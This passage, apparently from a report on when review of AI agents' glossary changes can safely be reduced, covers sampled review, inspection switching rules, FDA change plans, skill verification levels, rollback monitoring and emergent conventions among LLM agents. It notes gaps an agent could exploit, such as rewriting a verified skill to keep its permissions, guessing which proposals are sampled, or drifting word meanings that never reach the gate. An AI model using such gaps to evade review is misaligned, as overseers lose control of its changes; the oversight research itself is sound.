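The first ten new links were not a random sample, and they may have been the easiest ten if the list began with well-known languages. Even if the project had drawn ten at random and found them all correct, as many as 27 of the 109 could still have been wrong. The formula gives 28 because, as *SignalCount* (2026) explains, it slightly overestimates when the sample comes from a short list. A random sample of 42 with no errors would have ruled out six or more bad links. Checking all 109 would have taken less than two hours at one minute each.

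Confirming the package may still have been sensible, since a wrong Wikipedia link does little harm and is easy to correct. But those two facts and the later check have to justify the decision, because the ten reviews add little support. Lämmel leaves the reliability of the model's assessments to future evaluation.

### From past changes to future ones

A random sample supports a conclusion about the batch it came from. Applying that conclusion to later changes assumes that the process producing them has stayed the same.

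A new model version breaks that assumption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats any change to the model, prompts or surrounding software as a reason to reassess whether less review is justified. But at three proposals a week, another 59 reviews take almost 20 weeks, and by then the company may be about to change models again.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to treating old evidence as either fully valid or worthless. In their example, a self-driving car that had no failures in winter will now drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving situations and 14% of winter ones. Under their assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones.

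That ratio applies only to the paper's example, in which the car's software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to later work. A company that changes models would need separate evidence that the new one is no worse at this kind of change. It could test the new model on 50 old requests with known right answers. A better score on a general benchmark would be weaker evidence, because the benchmark may not measure how well the model writes definitions.

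A new domain can cause trouble even with the same model. Suppose 285 of the company's 300 clean synonyms concerned technical faults and 15 concerned billing. The upper limit on the defect rate would be about 1% for technical terms but 18% for billing terms. The agent might treat "credit" as a synonym for "refund", although a credit leaves the money in the customer's account. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But if the company used 100 classes and all had exactly the highest defect rate it tolerates, about five would still pass a 95% test by luck.

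Defects that share a cause tend to occur together. If the agent copies reply deadlines from a contract page, and someone replaces that page with an unfinished draft in June, every deadline the agent proposes after that may be wrong, even if it made no mistakes in May.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of such clusters. With *p* as the long-run defect rate and λ as the chance that one defect follows another, the probability of *n* clean changes in a row is

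(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*n* − 1).

When defects are independent, λ equals *p* and the expression reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% defect rate, a run of 59 clean changes has a probability of just under 5%. If nine in ten defects are followed immediately by another, the probability rises to 70%, and the company would need about 560 consecutive clean changes to support the same limit. When λ is 1, a clean run of any length has probability 1 − *p*, so a longer run adds no evidence. Random sampling from a finished batch avoids this problem for that batch, but it can't be used to predict whether a new cluster is about to begin.

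Severe but rare defects are the hardest case. In the earlier example, "asap" had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the company to break a large customer's contract. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean reviews, or 5,990 if reviewers catch only half the defects. At three proposals a week, even 2,995 reviews would take 19 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that for some actions, a local record can never justify more autonomy, even if every observed outcome has been good.

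A low failure rate can also add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. The record should therefore include the type of each defect as well as the number of defects. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that failure records without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In their example, a false alarm and a missed danger both count as failures. At the support company, a definition that wakes an engineer unnecessarily and one that hides an outage would each count as one defect.

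Failure rates may also differ with and without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to estimate the rate without review from the approval record alone.

### When proof costs more than the errors

Requiring this much evidence for every class of change would be wasteful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends automatically approving low-risk, reversible and routine actions and logging them for later audit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

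This objection is right for synonyms, since by the earlier figures reviewing them takes far more effort than it saves. Taneja and Weber acknowledge how much review their own method requires. Even for documentation edits, where they suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate, an agent with that rate would need 202 approvals on average to reach the required 29 in a row without a failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate would need about 34.

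Under the earlier cost rule, review is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*. The product *p* × *s* is the rate at which reviewers find defects. The company can measure this rate directly from its record and compare it with the break-even rate, *c* ÷ *L*, without knowing how many defects its reviewers miss. The table uses the same invented costs as before and gives the number of clean reviews that would put the 95% limit below the break-even rate.

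| Change | Review cost (*c*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Break-even rate of defects found | Clean reviews needed | Time for those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 17% | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| New billing label | 10 minutes | 400 minutes | 2.5% | 119 | 20 hours |
| Redefinition | 15 minutes | 3,000 minutes | 0.5% | 598 | 150 hours |

The company could reasonably skip even the 17 reviews of synonyms if it already has good reason to think that few synonyms are bad. If agents propose 500 new billing labels a year, 119 careful reviews could soon save more time than they take. If they propose 20, reviewing them all takes little more than three hours a year, so the company can keep doing so. A company that redefines ten entries a year would need about 60 years to collect 598 reviews, so it should keep reviewing each redefinition.

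Reviewers may also find few defects because they are poor at spotting them. In that case, the current review may not be worth the time it takes, but a better one might be.

The case for reducing review without evidence is weakest when someone has wrongly judged a change to be low-stakes. This could happen with a change to "asap" that might break a contract.

The company doesn't have to settle the question for all future synonyms at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about new types of aircraft. Flight tests can't establish that a type will never fail in its lifetime, but they may give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. After 59 clean reviews by people who catch 60% of defects, the upper limit on the defect rate for synonyms is about 8%. At that rate, repairs for 20 unreviewed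 synonyms next month would take about 50 minutes on average, while reviewing them would take 100.

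## Ways of reducing review and of restoring it

A company that no longer has people approve every change in a class still needs a way to catch bad ones. Four arrangements can replace that approval, and people still make some decisions under all of them.

| Arrangement | What goes ahead without a person | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | Every change outside the sample | The sampled changes, the sampling rate, and what to do about a defect |
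| Standing approval | Every change within stated limits | The limits, and every change outside them |
| Verification levels | Actions that a verified skill has declared | Whether to verify the skill, and in most cases any undeclared action |
| Monitoring with rollback | Every change, at least at first | Which signals to watch, and how to repair the effects of a bad change |

Reducing review can save a lot of money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. The model's processing made up 20% to 25%. Other workflows will differ.

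### Sampled review

In sampled review, a program picks a random share of the changes in a class and sends them to a person. The others take effect once they pass the machine checks.

Suppose the support company samples 10% of new synonyms. If the agent makes a single bad change, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. If the agent makes 20, the sample has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one. A reviewer who recognises every bad change in the sample would find them at these rates. A reviewer who recognises only 60% would find the single bad change 6% of the time and at least one of the 20 about 71% of the time.

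Sampling is therefore much better at revealing that an agent has begun to make mistakes than at stopping any particular mistake. A 10% sample contains, on average, only two of the 20 bad changes, and the other 18 stay in force until someone looks for them.

If a perfect reviewer checks a 10% sample, the first bad change they see is, on average, the tenth bad change the agent has made. The defect rate does not affect this average, although a lower rate makes the wait longer. Repairing the nine bad synonyms that got through takes four and a half hours at 30 minutes each. Repairing nine bad redefinitions would take 450 hours at the earlier figure of 3,000 minutes each. The company can accept the first loss but probably not the second, so it should keep requiring approval for each redefinition.

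A program should choose the sample, because reviewers may choose the proposals that look interesting or quick to read. It should choose after the agent has submitted its work. If the agent can tell which proposals a person will read, the sample may not represent the others.

### Switching rules from factory inspection

For decades, manufacturers and their customers have inspected samples from batches of goods, called lots, using rules for when to inspect more or less. A well-known set of these rules is in the US military standard *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (Department of Defense, 1989). Inspection starts at the normal level and moves between levels as follows.

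| Change of level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors have accepted the last 10 lots, their samples contained few defects in total, production is steady, and the people responsible want less inspection |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot or get an inconclusive result, production becomes irregular, or there is some other good reason |
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
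| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept 5 lots in a row |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Inspectors have rejected 5 lots at the tightened level |

After a stop, sampling can resume only when the producer has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.

The current international version is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart of the rules in an earlier edition, gives the same thresholds for tightening and stopping, but requires a running score of at least 30 to reduce inspection. The 2026 edition adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip some randomly chosen lots entirely once both the producer and the product have qualified. The standard isn't limited to physical goods, since ISO lists records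 and administrative procedures among its uses.

Under these rules, a producer needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and can lose it with one bad lot. ISO also describes tightening as automatic, but lets the responsible authority decide whether to reduce inspection. A company could copy this by letting software restore review automatically while requiring a person to approve any reduction.

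Suppose agents propose 50 synonyms a week. A reviewer reads 20 at random, and the week's batch passes only if all 20 are sound, though the published plans often allow a few defects in a sample. If the batch fails, someone reads the other 30. Ten passing weeks give 200 reviews without a defect, so the zero-defect formula puts the upper limit on the defect rate at about 1.5%. The rule is strict, because an agent with a defect rate of 1% has only a 13% chance of passing ten weeks in a row. It also detects a serious decline quickly. If the defect rate rises to 5%, each batch has a 64% chance of failing, and the chance of two failures within three weeks, which would trigger tightened review, is about 71%.

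At three proposals a week, the same 200 reviews would take more than a year, so a small company may never qualify for reduced review this way. The method is for a continuing series of lots, and ISO has users apply it separately to each producer and process, so a glossary would need a separate record for each model.

Many industries did not apply the switching rules, for "a variety of reasons or excuses", according to the introduction to a 1985 ISO standard reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995). Some claimed that their product was special, others that their lots were small or their production intermittent. A support team could use the same excuses to keep review low after a bad month. Intermittent production is a fair reason not to reduce review under these rules, but a poor one for reducing it without any rules.

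### Standing approval

A standing approval covers a class of changes in advance, so its limits must be precise enough to tell whether a later change falls inside them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out such limits for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer may want to improve a device's model repeatedly after the FDA has authorised the device, and applying again for each improvement would be slow.

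The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets the manufacturer include its planned changes in the original application. The plan should contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan describes without applying again. The December 2024 version, as the consultancy Innolitics reproduces it, says the methods must keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", so good average results would not be enough if the device had become worse for one group of patients.

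According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. Any change that the plan doesn't cover, or that fails the plan's methods or acceptance criteria, needs a new application. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a scan-reading model on images from new hospitals, provided that it still detects at least 95% of tumours. If the retrained model detects 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to make the device look for a second disease.

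The FDA still decides what may change and how the manufacturer must test it, but it no longer sees every result before a change affects patients. The arrangement therefore depends on the manufacturer testing honestly and competently. The guidance sets out a procedure and doesn't compare the safety of devices updated this way with that of other devices.

The support company could write a similar plan for synonyms:

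- An agent may add up to five synonyms to an existing entry. It may not remove a synonym, change a definition or use a word that appears in a customer contract.
- Before a synonym takes effect, a program applies it to last month's tickets. The synonym passes if it moves no more than ten of them to another queue.
- If a synonym turns out to be wrong, staff expect to spend about half an hour correcting tickets, and the old entry remains available.

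Under this plan, "reimbursement" might become a synonym for "refund" without anyone reading the proposal, because it moves only four tickets. "Asap" would have moved 60 tickets into the urgent queue, so it fails the test and goes to a person, even though nobody knew in advance that this word could flood the four-hour queue. The limit of five synonyms applies to those added since a person last approved the entry.

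Someone has to approve the plan itself at least as carefully as they would a redefinition, and the plan should have an end date. A limit of ten tickets may be sensible for a company that handles 1,000 a month, but it could become too strict or too loose after a few years.

### Verification levels for skills

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), Alfredo Metere of Enclawed proposes making human approval depend on how well a skill has been verified. He argues that a person who has to approve every risky action by every skill will soon approve everything, so their time should go to unverified skills. Enclawed is the company behind the open-source framework that the paper describes.

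The scheme separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. An action is reversible if the software can restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation, for example by discarding a file edit held in memory. Sending an email or making a payment is irreversible. Reversible actions never need human approval. Whether an irreversible action needs approval depends on which of four levels the skill has reached.

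| Level | What has happened before use | When a person has to approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that its actions stay within a declared list | When the action is outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | When the action is outside the list |
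| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | When the action is outside the list |

The number of approvals therefore drops from "unverified" to "declared" and then stays the same. During each session at the "tested" level, the software also compares its log of approved actions with what actually changed, and stops the session if the two differ. The "formal" level works the same way during use, and Metere calls it aspirational for now. The paper is inconsistent about undeclared actions. In one passage the software refuses them outright, while in another it refers them to a person or a written policy for a decision.

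Suppose the support company's refund skill makes 40 refunds a day, and a person approves each one while the skill is unverified. Once a trusted employee has read the skill and confirmed that it only looks up orders and pays refunds, the refunds go ahead without a prompt. Emailing a customer list to an outside address would still fall outside the skill's declared list of actions. The company has replaced 40 small decisions a day with one larger decision, so a careless reading by that employee would affect every refund.

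Agents can't edit a skill they are using without approval. Any attempt counts as an irreversible action and goes through the approval gate, and the log records fingerprints of the old and new text whether or not the change goes ahead. An approved edit creates a new version of the skill, which someone must verify before the next session. The software also can't raise a skill's level during a session. Without these rules, an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite its instructions and keep the permissions given to the old text.

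Metere tested the comparison between the log and the actual changes in 27,000 simulated runs, in which software agents worked on small sets of files. In four-fifths of the runs, the test program planted a fault, such as a change that bypassed the gate or a log entry for something that never happened. The comparison found every fault and raised no false alarms. This is a useful test of the code, but the result was close to guaranteed, because any such comparison that works as designed must detect the types of fault that were planted.

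In a second test, ten families of language models generated 9,724 messages, about half of them meant to be harmful. The basic version of the framework blocked 76.3% of those and none of the legitimate messages, while a fuller version blocked 80.2% and 0.6%, respectively. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to attack or produced broken text, so that their messages contained no real fault. In the simulated runs, software approved every irreversible action. Neither test measured whether people make better decisions when they see fewer requests, which is the main argument for the scheme.

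The scheme also has an important gap for shared conventions. The comparison covers which action took place and on which file, but not what the agent wrote. If a person approves an edit to the glossary and the agent writes a wrong definition of "urgent", the log and the file still match. A glossary edit that the software can undo also counts as reversible, so it wouldn't need a person's approval. To require approval, a company using these levels would have to classify edits to definitions as irreversible, because restoring the text doesn't undo what agents have already done based on the edit.

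### Monitoring with rollback

Monitoring with rollback lets a class of changes take effect without prior human approval and relies on a program to restore the old text when there are signs of trouble. People choose the signals and thresholds beforehand and deal with any damage afterwards.

A lower threshold detects a harmful synonym sooner but causes more false alarms. With 200 urgent tickets in a month of 20 working days, the company gets an average of ten a day. Suppose a program withdraws the latest synonym whenever 20 or more urgent tickets arrive in one day. If the daily number varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), a false alarm happens about once in 290 working days. A synonym that doubles the number of urgent tickets triggers the alarm after about two days. One that raises it from 10 a day to 13 goes unnoticed for an average of 23 working days, and by then about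 70 extra tickets have entered the four-hour queue. Lowering the threshold to 17 would cut that delay to six days but cause a false alarm about every 37 working days.

A count also misses changes whose effects cancel out. If a new definition removed the label from 50 tickets a month and added it to 50 others, the total would stay at 200. The company would need a more specific signal, such as the number of tickets on which a person corrects the label.

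Rollback is easier if each ticket records which version of the glossary the agent used. Staff can then find every ticket labelled under the withdrawn version, including those that lost a label. Software cannot undo a missed deadline, so staff still have to decide whether to contact customers who received a late reply.

### How MEDLINE indexing became automatic

Oversight of one large labelling system has shrunk over more than 20 years. The US National Library of Medicine runs MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, and PubMed, the website people use to search it. To make articles easier to find, the library labels them with terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), its controlled vocabulary. Human indexers used to read each article and choose its terms.

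| Date | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Suggested terms | Chose the terms for every article |
| 2011 | Produced the first set of terms for 14 journals | Reviewed those terms and indexed all other journals |
| 2019 | Indexed some journals by itself | Reviewed selected articles |
| April 2022 | Indexed every journal | Reviewed and corrected some of the results |
| April 2024 | Indexed every journal with a new algorithm | Reviewed about a third of the articles |

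The first steps resembled reducing review for one class of work at a time, based on measured performance. The National Library of Medicine says it chose the first 14 journals because the software had done well on them, and the number grew to 89 by 2013. Articles from these journals still went through the normal manual review. Indexers consulted the software's suggestions for about 58% of the articles they indexed themselves.

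The National Library of Medicine also had practical reasons for the later steps. Its 2021 announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *National Library of Medicine (NLM) is Transitioning to Automated MeSH Indexing* (2021), cites the need for timely indexing and the growing volume of literature. In the 2021 financial year, an article indexed entirely by people waited 145 days on average, according to the library, while automatic indexing generally takes a day.

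The library later published figures on the accuracy of its algorithms. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) compares the algorithm in use until April 2024, MTIA, with its replacement, a neural network called MTIX. On about 40,000 randomly chosen citations, it measured agreement with human indexing by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's terms that match the human ones) and recall (the share of the human terms that the software found):

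F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The overall score rose from 58% to 74%, and the score for publication types, such as "clinical trial", rose from 67% to 88%. According to the bulletin, precision stayed about the same and MTIX correctly applied 50% more terms. If precision was 80% for both algorithms, for example, recall must have risen from about 46% to 69%, and MTIX would still miss about three in ten of the terms that a person chose. Some of these omissions may not be errors, since two human indexers can also choose different terms for the same article.

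The library had therefore automated the indexing of all its journals two years before it had the better algorithm. This may still have been right, because a searcher may prefer incomplete labels today to better ones in five months. But the decision was a judgement about that trade-off, and the scores don't show that the software had matched the indexers.

These are the library's own measurements. A pilot study in the Journal of the Medical Library Association, *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* (2023), appeared before MTIX came into use, so its findings can't establish how accurate the present system is.

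The remaining human work concentrates on articles where mistakes matter most. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, curators review publications such as systematic reviews and clinical trials, as well as articles about genes or proteins, which are among the most common search topics. The National Library of Medicine adds cases of known ambiguity and random sets of articles, which can reveal problems in areas that nobody considered risky. Most of this review happens after publication. According to a 2024 National Library of Medicine presentation, the software indexes an article within 24 hours, and curation generally follows within two weeks.

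Each record also shows whether software alone indexed the article or a person reviewed the result, and PubMed users can search by this distinction. If the library found a systematic fault in the algorithm, it could use these records to identify the articles that nobody had checked. Users can also report errors.

Some errors are hard for reviewers to catch if they check the terms against the same limited text the algorithm used. The algorithm uses only an article's title and abstract, and the National Library of Medicine (2024) acknowledged that this could make side effects reported only in the full text harder to find. A curator who reads only the abstract would miss them too.

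The National Library of Medicine's algorithm, MTIX, indexes articles with MeSH terms, as *Use of MeSH in Indexing* explains, but the library's staff still maintain the vocabulary and decide what the terms mean. The case is good evidence that a careful organisation can reduce review of individual labels over many years, but it gives no reason to let software redefine "urgent". MTIX was trained on articles published between 2007 and 2022, so its training data may include few examples of any term that the library added later. People therefore need to check more of the labels for a while after the vocabulary changes.

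### How users change their own review

Users of coding agents often reduce review without a plan. The survey by Salerno and colleagues found that some had become less careful with permission prompts over time, but most still looked more closely at risky requests. Many therefore seem to have adopted a rough form of risk-based review. Their answers don't show whether they made up for reading less by monitoring more, for example by watching the agent work and interrupting it when it went wrong. Product design also influences these habits. Because automatic approval is the default in Claude Code, a new user may never get used to reading each request.

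An informal reduction in review has no sampling rate, no record of what the user skipped and no mechanism for restoring review. It can still catch more errors than a small formal sample would. Suppose, in line with Anthropic's test of permission prompts, that a glossary reviewer who reads all 80 proposals a day catches 5% of the defects, while one who reads a random 16 catches 17% of the defects in those 16. Because the sample covers a fifth of the proposals, the second reviewer finds only 3.4% of all defects. At that rate, the sample would have to cover about 30% of the proposals to match the first reviewer. If the second reviewer read carefully enough to catch 60% of the defects in the sample, however, they would find 12% of the total. Sampling therefore improves detection only if reviewers use the time they save to read much more carefully.

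### When to restore review

Reasons for restoring review are easier to agree on before anyone has a stake in keeping review low. The support company should write these reasons down when it approves the reduction, and software should apply them where it can. Agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

Review should resume for every class the model works on when the model changes, or when its instructions or tools change in a major way, because the old record came from a different process. A company may not notice when its supplier updates the model, so each proposal should include the model's version. To reduce the reviewing needed during the transition, the company can have the old and new models draft the same week's proposals and ask a person to read the ones that differ. This won't reveal mistakes that both models make, so a random sample of the matching drafts is also worth reading.

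The response to a defect should depend on how serious it is. The Department of Defense classifies defects as critical, major or minor, and applies the switching rules to each class separately. At the support company, if a synonym leads to a breach of a customer's contract, full review of synonyms should resume the same day. If a synonym sends two tickets to the wrong queue, the return to full review can wait until a pattern emerges, such as two failed batches out of five. Otherwise, minor mistakes would keep bringing back a review that takes more work than it saves.

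Finding a defect is also a reason to check earlier changes. If the company reviews 10% of changes and finds one bad one, it can roughly estimate that the agent made ten, nine of which are in use. Staff should start with the changes most likely to share the cause, such as everything the agent drafted from the same contract page. Increased review should continue until someone has dealt with that cause. MIL-STD-1916, a later US military standard that eMilSpec reproduces, requires this and five accepted lots in a row before tightened inspection can end.

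A new domain calls for review even if the agent and its instructions stay the same. Pan argues similarly in The Business Times that as an agent takes on new tasks, banks should check whether the points where it hands over to a person still match the risks. Suppose the support company starts to sell equipment as well as software. "Return" used to mean going back to an earlier screen, but customers now use it for sending back a faulty router. A program can flag proposals that concern a product or queue missing from the reviewed record, but a person who knows the business may have to point out that an old word has a new use.

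A surge in proposals can weaken sampling without anyone changing the rules. If the number of synonyms rises from 100 a month to 1,000 and the reviewer keeps reading ten, the sampling rate falls from 10% to 1%. On average, 99 bad changes would then get through before the reviewer saw one. Reading 100 instead would restore the rate, but the reviewer may rush. It is safer to limit how many unreviewed changes can take effect each week and leave the others waiting. A surge may also come from a fault, such as an agent that keeps resubmitting the same idea in different words, so someone should find the cause.

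### Do reviewers lose their skill?

An objection to all these arrangements is that people who seldom review get worse at it. When the company changes models and restores full review, its reviewers may not have read a proposed definition closely for a year. The people it relies on in an emergency would then be out of practice, a problem Bainbridge pointed out long ago about automation. The decline is also hard to notice, because reviewers who have lost skill report fewer defects, which makes the agent's record seem to improve.

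Reviewers can still get some practice when review is reduced. If the company samples 10% of 100 synonyms a month, it has ten real cases to review. If five people share them, each reads two, which may be too few to stay in practice, so it would be better to give two people five each and rotate the job every few months. Planted errors can add difficult cases that rarely occur naturally, and tracking how many are caught gives some warning if reviewers' skill declines. The company could also review every proposal for one week each quarter to check whether it has enough capable reviewers for a real emergency.

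Constant review can also weaken reviewers' skills, since people who approve hundreds of proposals may get into the habit of skimming. Some of the knowledge they need comes from other work. An employee who deals with customers every day will still know which contracts promise a two-day reply, even after months without reading a glossary proposal. They are more likely to forget how the entries relate to each other and which mistakes agents tend to make.

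The reply is weaker when reviewers only correct an agent's work. Curators at the National Library of Medicine start from the terms chosen by its algorithm, MTIX, and may change them. They get regular practice at correcting, but they may leave a plausible wrong term in place or overlook a term that the algorithm left out. The library tested MTIX against human indexing of articles published between 2017 and 2022, and it needs fresh human judgements to repeat the test on newer articles. Asking indexers to label a few hundred new articles a year without seeing the algorithm's output would provide those judgements and keep up the indexers' skill. The support company could do the same on a small scale by having a person write every tenth definition before opening the agent's draft.

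## Changes of meaning that never reach the gate

An approval gate applies only to changes that someone proposes. A term such as "urgent" can take on a new meaning while its approved glossary entry stays the same. Agents may settle on a usage among themselves, a model may interpret the definition differently from the people who approved it, or the facts behind the definition may change. None of these changes produces a pull request, so even perfect reviewers would miss them.

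### Conventions that form through use

Language models can agree on a word without anyone choosing it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all running the same model, and a list of ten letters to use as names. Each turn had five steps:

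1. A program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent received the rules, the letters in random order, and a record of its last five turns, including both players' choices and the points scored.
3. Both agents chose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50.
5. The program added the result to both agents' records.

The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a group, so agents had no incentive to bring everyone into agreement. The groups still came to use a single letter. Groups using three of the four models did so by the 15th population round (a unit of time adjusted for group size). Those using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

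Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When the list covered the whole alphabet, they settled on "A", which single agents already preferred. But a group can also favour a name that its members don't favour individually. In a test with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference on their first turn, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third turn the figure was 56.3%, because the agents treated the two letters differently in similar situations. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. M then appeared in more successful matches, which reinforced its lead. Testing one agent at the start of the game would not have revealed this effect, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

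Established conventions could also change. After a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the share was 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

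Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. They point out that the program narrows an agent's options to the matched word after a success, which makes another match more likely. They also gave the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data.

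Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked described the game as having one opponent. They argue that an agent that stuck to its first successful letter would delay agreement in a group, since different pairs succeed with different letters. Agents following a memorised script would also not give up an agreed letter when a few others kept using another.

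For a company, it matters little whether agents invent a convention or imitate one from their training data, because either way they may share a usage that nobody approved. The difference matters more for predicting where this will happen, because agents that behave this way only when they recognise a game with points may not do so when they label support tickets.

### How memory affects shared language

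In the original game, any two agents could meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and a memory of its last two, five or ten turns. They ran 432 simulations on eight networks with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In networks where short paths connected all the agents, a longer memory slowed the group down. In networks with tighter clusters, it helped the agents settle sooner, but on several competing letters. Agents that linked separate clusters coordinated less well than agents inside a cluster.

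A support company could have the same problem if its billing agents and technical agents each exchange tickets mostly within their own team. Each team could use "urgent" consistently, but with its own meaning. A triage agent that serves both teams would run into the difference first, so its disputed labels are a good place to look for such differences.

The form of the memory matters as well as its length. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running GPT-5.4 mini invent a code for eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of the objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender sent a short string of letters, the receiver guessed the target, and both then saw the right answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

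All the agents could see their last 20 rounds, and some could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words. With 25 possible codes, pairs with notebooks were right in 86.7% of the last 50 rounds, and pairs without them in 74.7%. But in a test with 27 codes, the accuracy of pairs with notebooks fell from 76.7% in the third quarter of the game to 65.3% in the last. The senders' notes suggest that they had begun to use old codes for different objects, which made the receivers' past experience misleading. Talebirad and colleagues call this convention drift. Agents that kept a list of separate entries did worse still, at 52.7%, as outdated and conflicting entries piled up.

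The best result in that test, 82.7%, came from a shared table that the program compiled from successful rounds and that both agents could read but not edit. This suggests that a common glossary agents can't edit works better than private notes on what its words mean. But the evidence is slight, because each kind of memory was tested in only three runs of one small model, and the researchers call their results indicative. They suggest telling senders to treat established codes as fixed, but haven't tested whether this prevents drift.

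### From games to support tickets

None of these games gave agents a written definition. The support agents have one, and coding agents followed even outdated instruction files in about nine out of ten choices. The games therefore don't show that agents would override a clear entry. They give more reason to expect drift where the entry leaves a choice open. For example, an agent can learn from "Reply within four hours" what to do with an urgent ticket, but not which customers are owed such a reply. It may fill this gap by looking at how others labelled similar tickets.

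Players also learned after every turn whether they had matched, whereas a triage agent may never be told that a label was wrong. Without that feedback, agents may take longer to converge on a common usage, or may each drift in a different direction. Many deployed agents also start each task with no memory of the last one. But if they can search old tickets, those tickets serve much the same purpose as the players' records, and agents may copy a few wrong labels onto later tickets.

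Larger groups of agents may offer no protection. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions instead of names, in groups of 20 to 500 agents running three newer models. The majority's pull on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly as the groups got larger.

### Words that a model reads differently

A model may give a word a meaning that no person would guess. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found examples by teaching models new words. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In neologism learning, researchers add an embedding for an invented word and train only those numbers. They put the word into requests like "Give me a ___ answer" and supply answers that share a feature, such as being one sentence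 long. Training adjusts the embedding until the word makes such answers likely.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, a step they call self-verbalization. The model had never seen a definition, so its account could have been wrong. To test that account, they replaced the invented word in the request with the model's own description or synonym and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this test plug-in evaluation.

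In an informal first experiment, the invented word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma 3, a small Google model, gave "lack" as a synonym. Few people would take "Give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

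They then tested seven features with 100 questions each. The table gives results for four features and the average for all seven. A score of 100% means the answers changed as much as the training examples differed from the model's usual answers.

| Feature of the training answers | Invented word | Model's long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
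| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
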